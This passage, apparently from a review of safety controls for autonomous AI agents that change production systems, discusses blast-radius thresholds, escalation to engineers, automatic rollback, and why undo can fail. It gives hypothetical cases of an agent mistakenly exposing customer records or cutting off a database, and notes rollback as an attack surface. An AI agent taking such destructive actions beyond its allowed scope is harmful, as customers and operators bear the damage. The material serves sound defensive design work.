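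A fixed limit would be safer. An operator could replace *B*max with the largest blast radius they are willing to accept and send any action above it to a person. GuardedAct already labels each action's risk as low, medium or high by comparing *B* with 50 past incidents. But its decision rule uses only *RC*, so a high-risk label doesn't by itself stop an action.

### Blast radius in a large production network

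*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, by Malik (2026) of Microsoft's Azure Networking group, describes a system of agents that repairs a major cloud provider's network. Before each change, the system uses the network's layout to work out which services and customers a failure would affect, confirms that there is enough spare equipment to do without the device being changed, and looks for other operations in progress that could compound the effect. If the result of these checks exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the change and calls an engineer.

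The third check could catch two approved drains that together would leave a service short of capacity, but only if it reserves the spare capacity when it approves the first.

The system saves a device's configuration before changing it. A verification agent then compares the device with the expected result and monitors it for a set period. If verification fails or health measurements fall below a threshold, the system restores the saved configuration without waiting for human approval. It also limits how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once. If repairs for one kind of incident fail too often, the agents lose some authority over that kind. If failures rise across all kinds of incident, the whole system can switch to only giving advice.

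Malik describes this design in much more detail than the evidence that it works. The paper reports that agents resolved over 90% of well-understood incidents by themselves and took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. It also reports that every automatic rollback recovered in time and that no action exceeded its predicted blast radius. But it doesn't give the number of incidents, actions or rollbacks behind these figures, or a formula for the blast radius.

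The missing counts matter most for the perfect results. A perfect record over 20 rollbacks would leave the true failure rate largely unknown, while one over 20,000 would put it close to zero. The claim about blast radius also depends on how cautious the predictions were, since a system that predicts every change could affect a whole data centre will rarely be proved wrong. Malik's account usefully describes how a large operator arranges its controls, but another company can't use it to estimate how often those controls will fail.

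### Why undo can fail

Rollback restores settings and data, but it can't undo a disclosure. If an agent makes a storage area public and someone copies the customer records, making it private again only prevents further copying. If the records include passwords, the company also has to replace them, which compensates for the exposure but doesn't recover the copied data.

Other systems may also react to a mistake before it is undone. Suppose an agent cuts off the main order database by mistake, and failover software promotes the standby to replace it. Restoring the old connection could leave both databases accepting orders, with different records in each. The right repair is to keep the standby in charge and bring the old database up to date, which can't be worked out from a snapshot taken before the mistake. Rolling back a software release can also cause a second outage if the new release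 has saved records in a format that the old one can't read.

A rollback is itself a privileged action. Restoring a database overwrites data, and restoring old access rules can bring back a permission that an administrator has since removed. Rolling back a release can reopen a security hole that it fixed. An attacker who can trigger rollbacks may not need any other access. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) list rollback as an attack surface in *Always-On Agents*, their survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and other stored state. They also found that researchers had focused more on accumulating and retrieving that state than on recovering it.

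A narrow credential can prevent an agent from undoing its own change. An agent with permission only to remove one firewall rule can't put the rule back, because adding a rule is a different operation. Giving the agent general authority over the firewall would make undo possible, but it would also make many worse mistakes possible. A narrower solution is to give a separate service permission, for the next hour, to restore that one rule to its recorded value. Before restoring the rule, the service should check whether anyone has edited it since the agent's change. If an engineer has, the service should ask them before overwriting their work.
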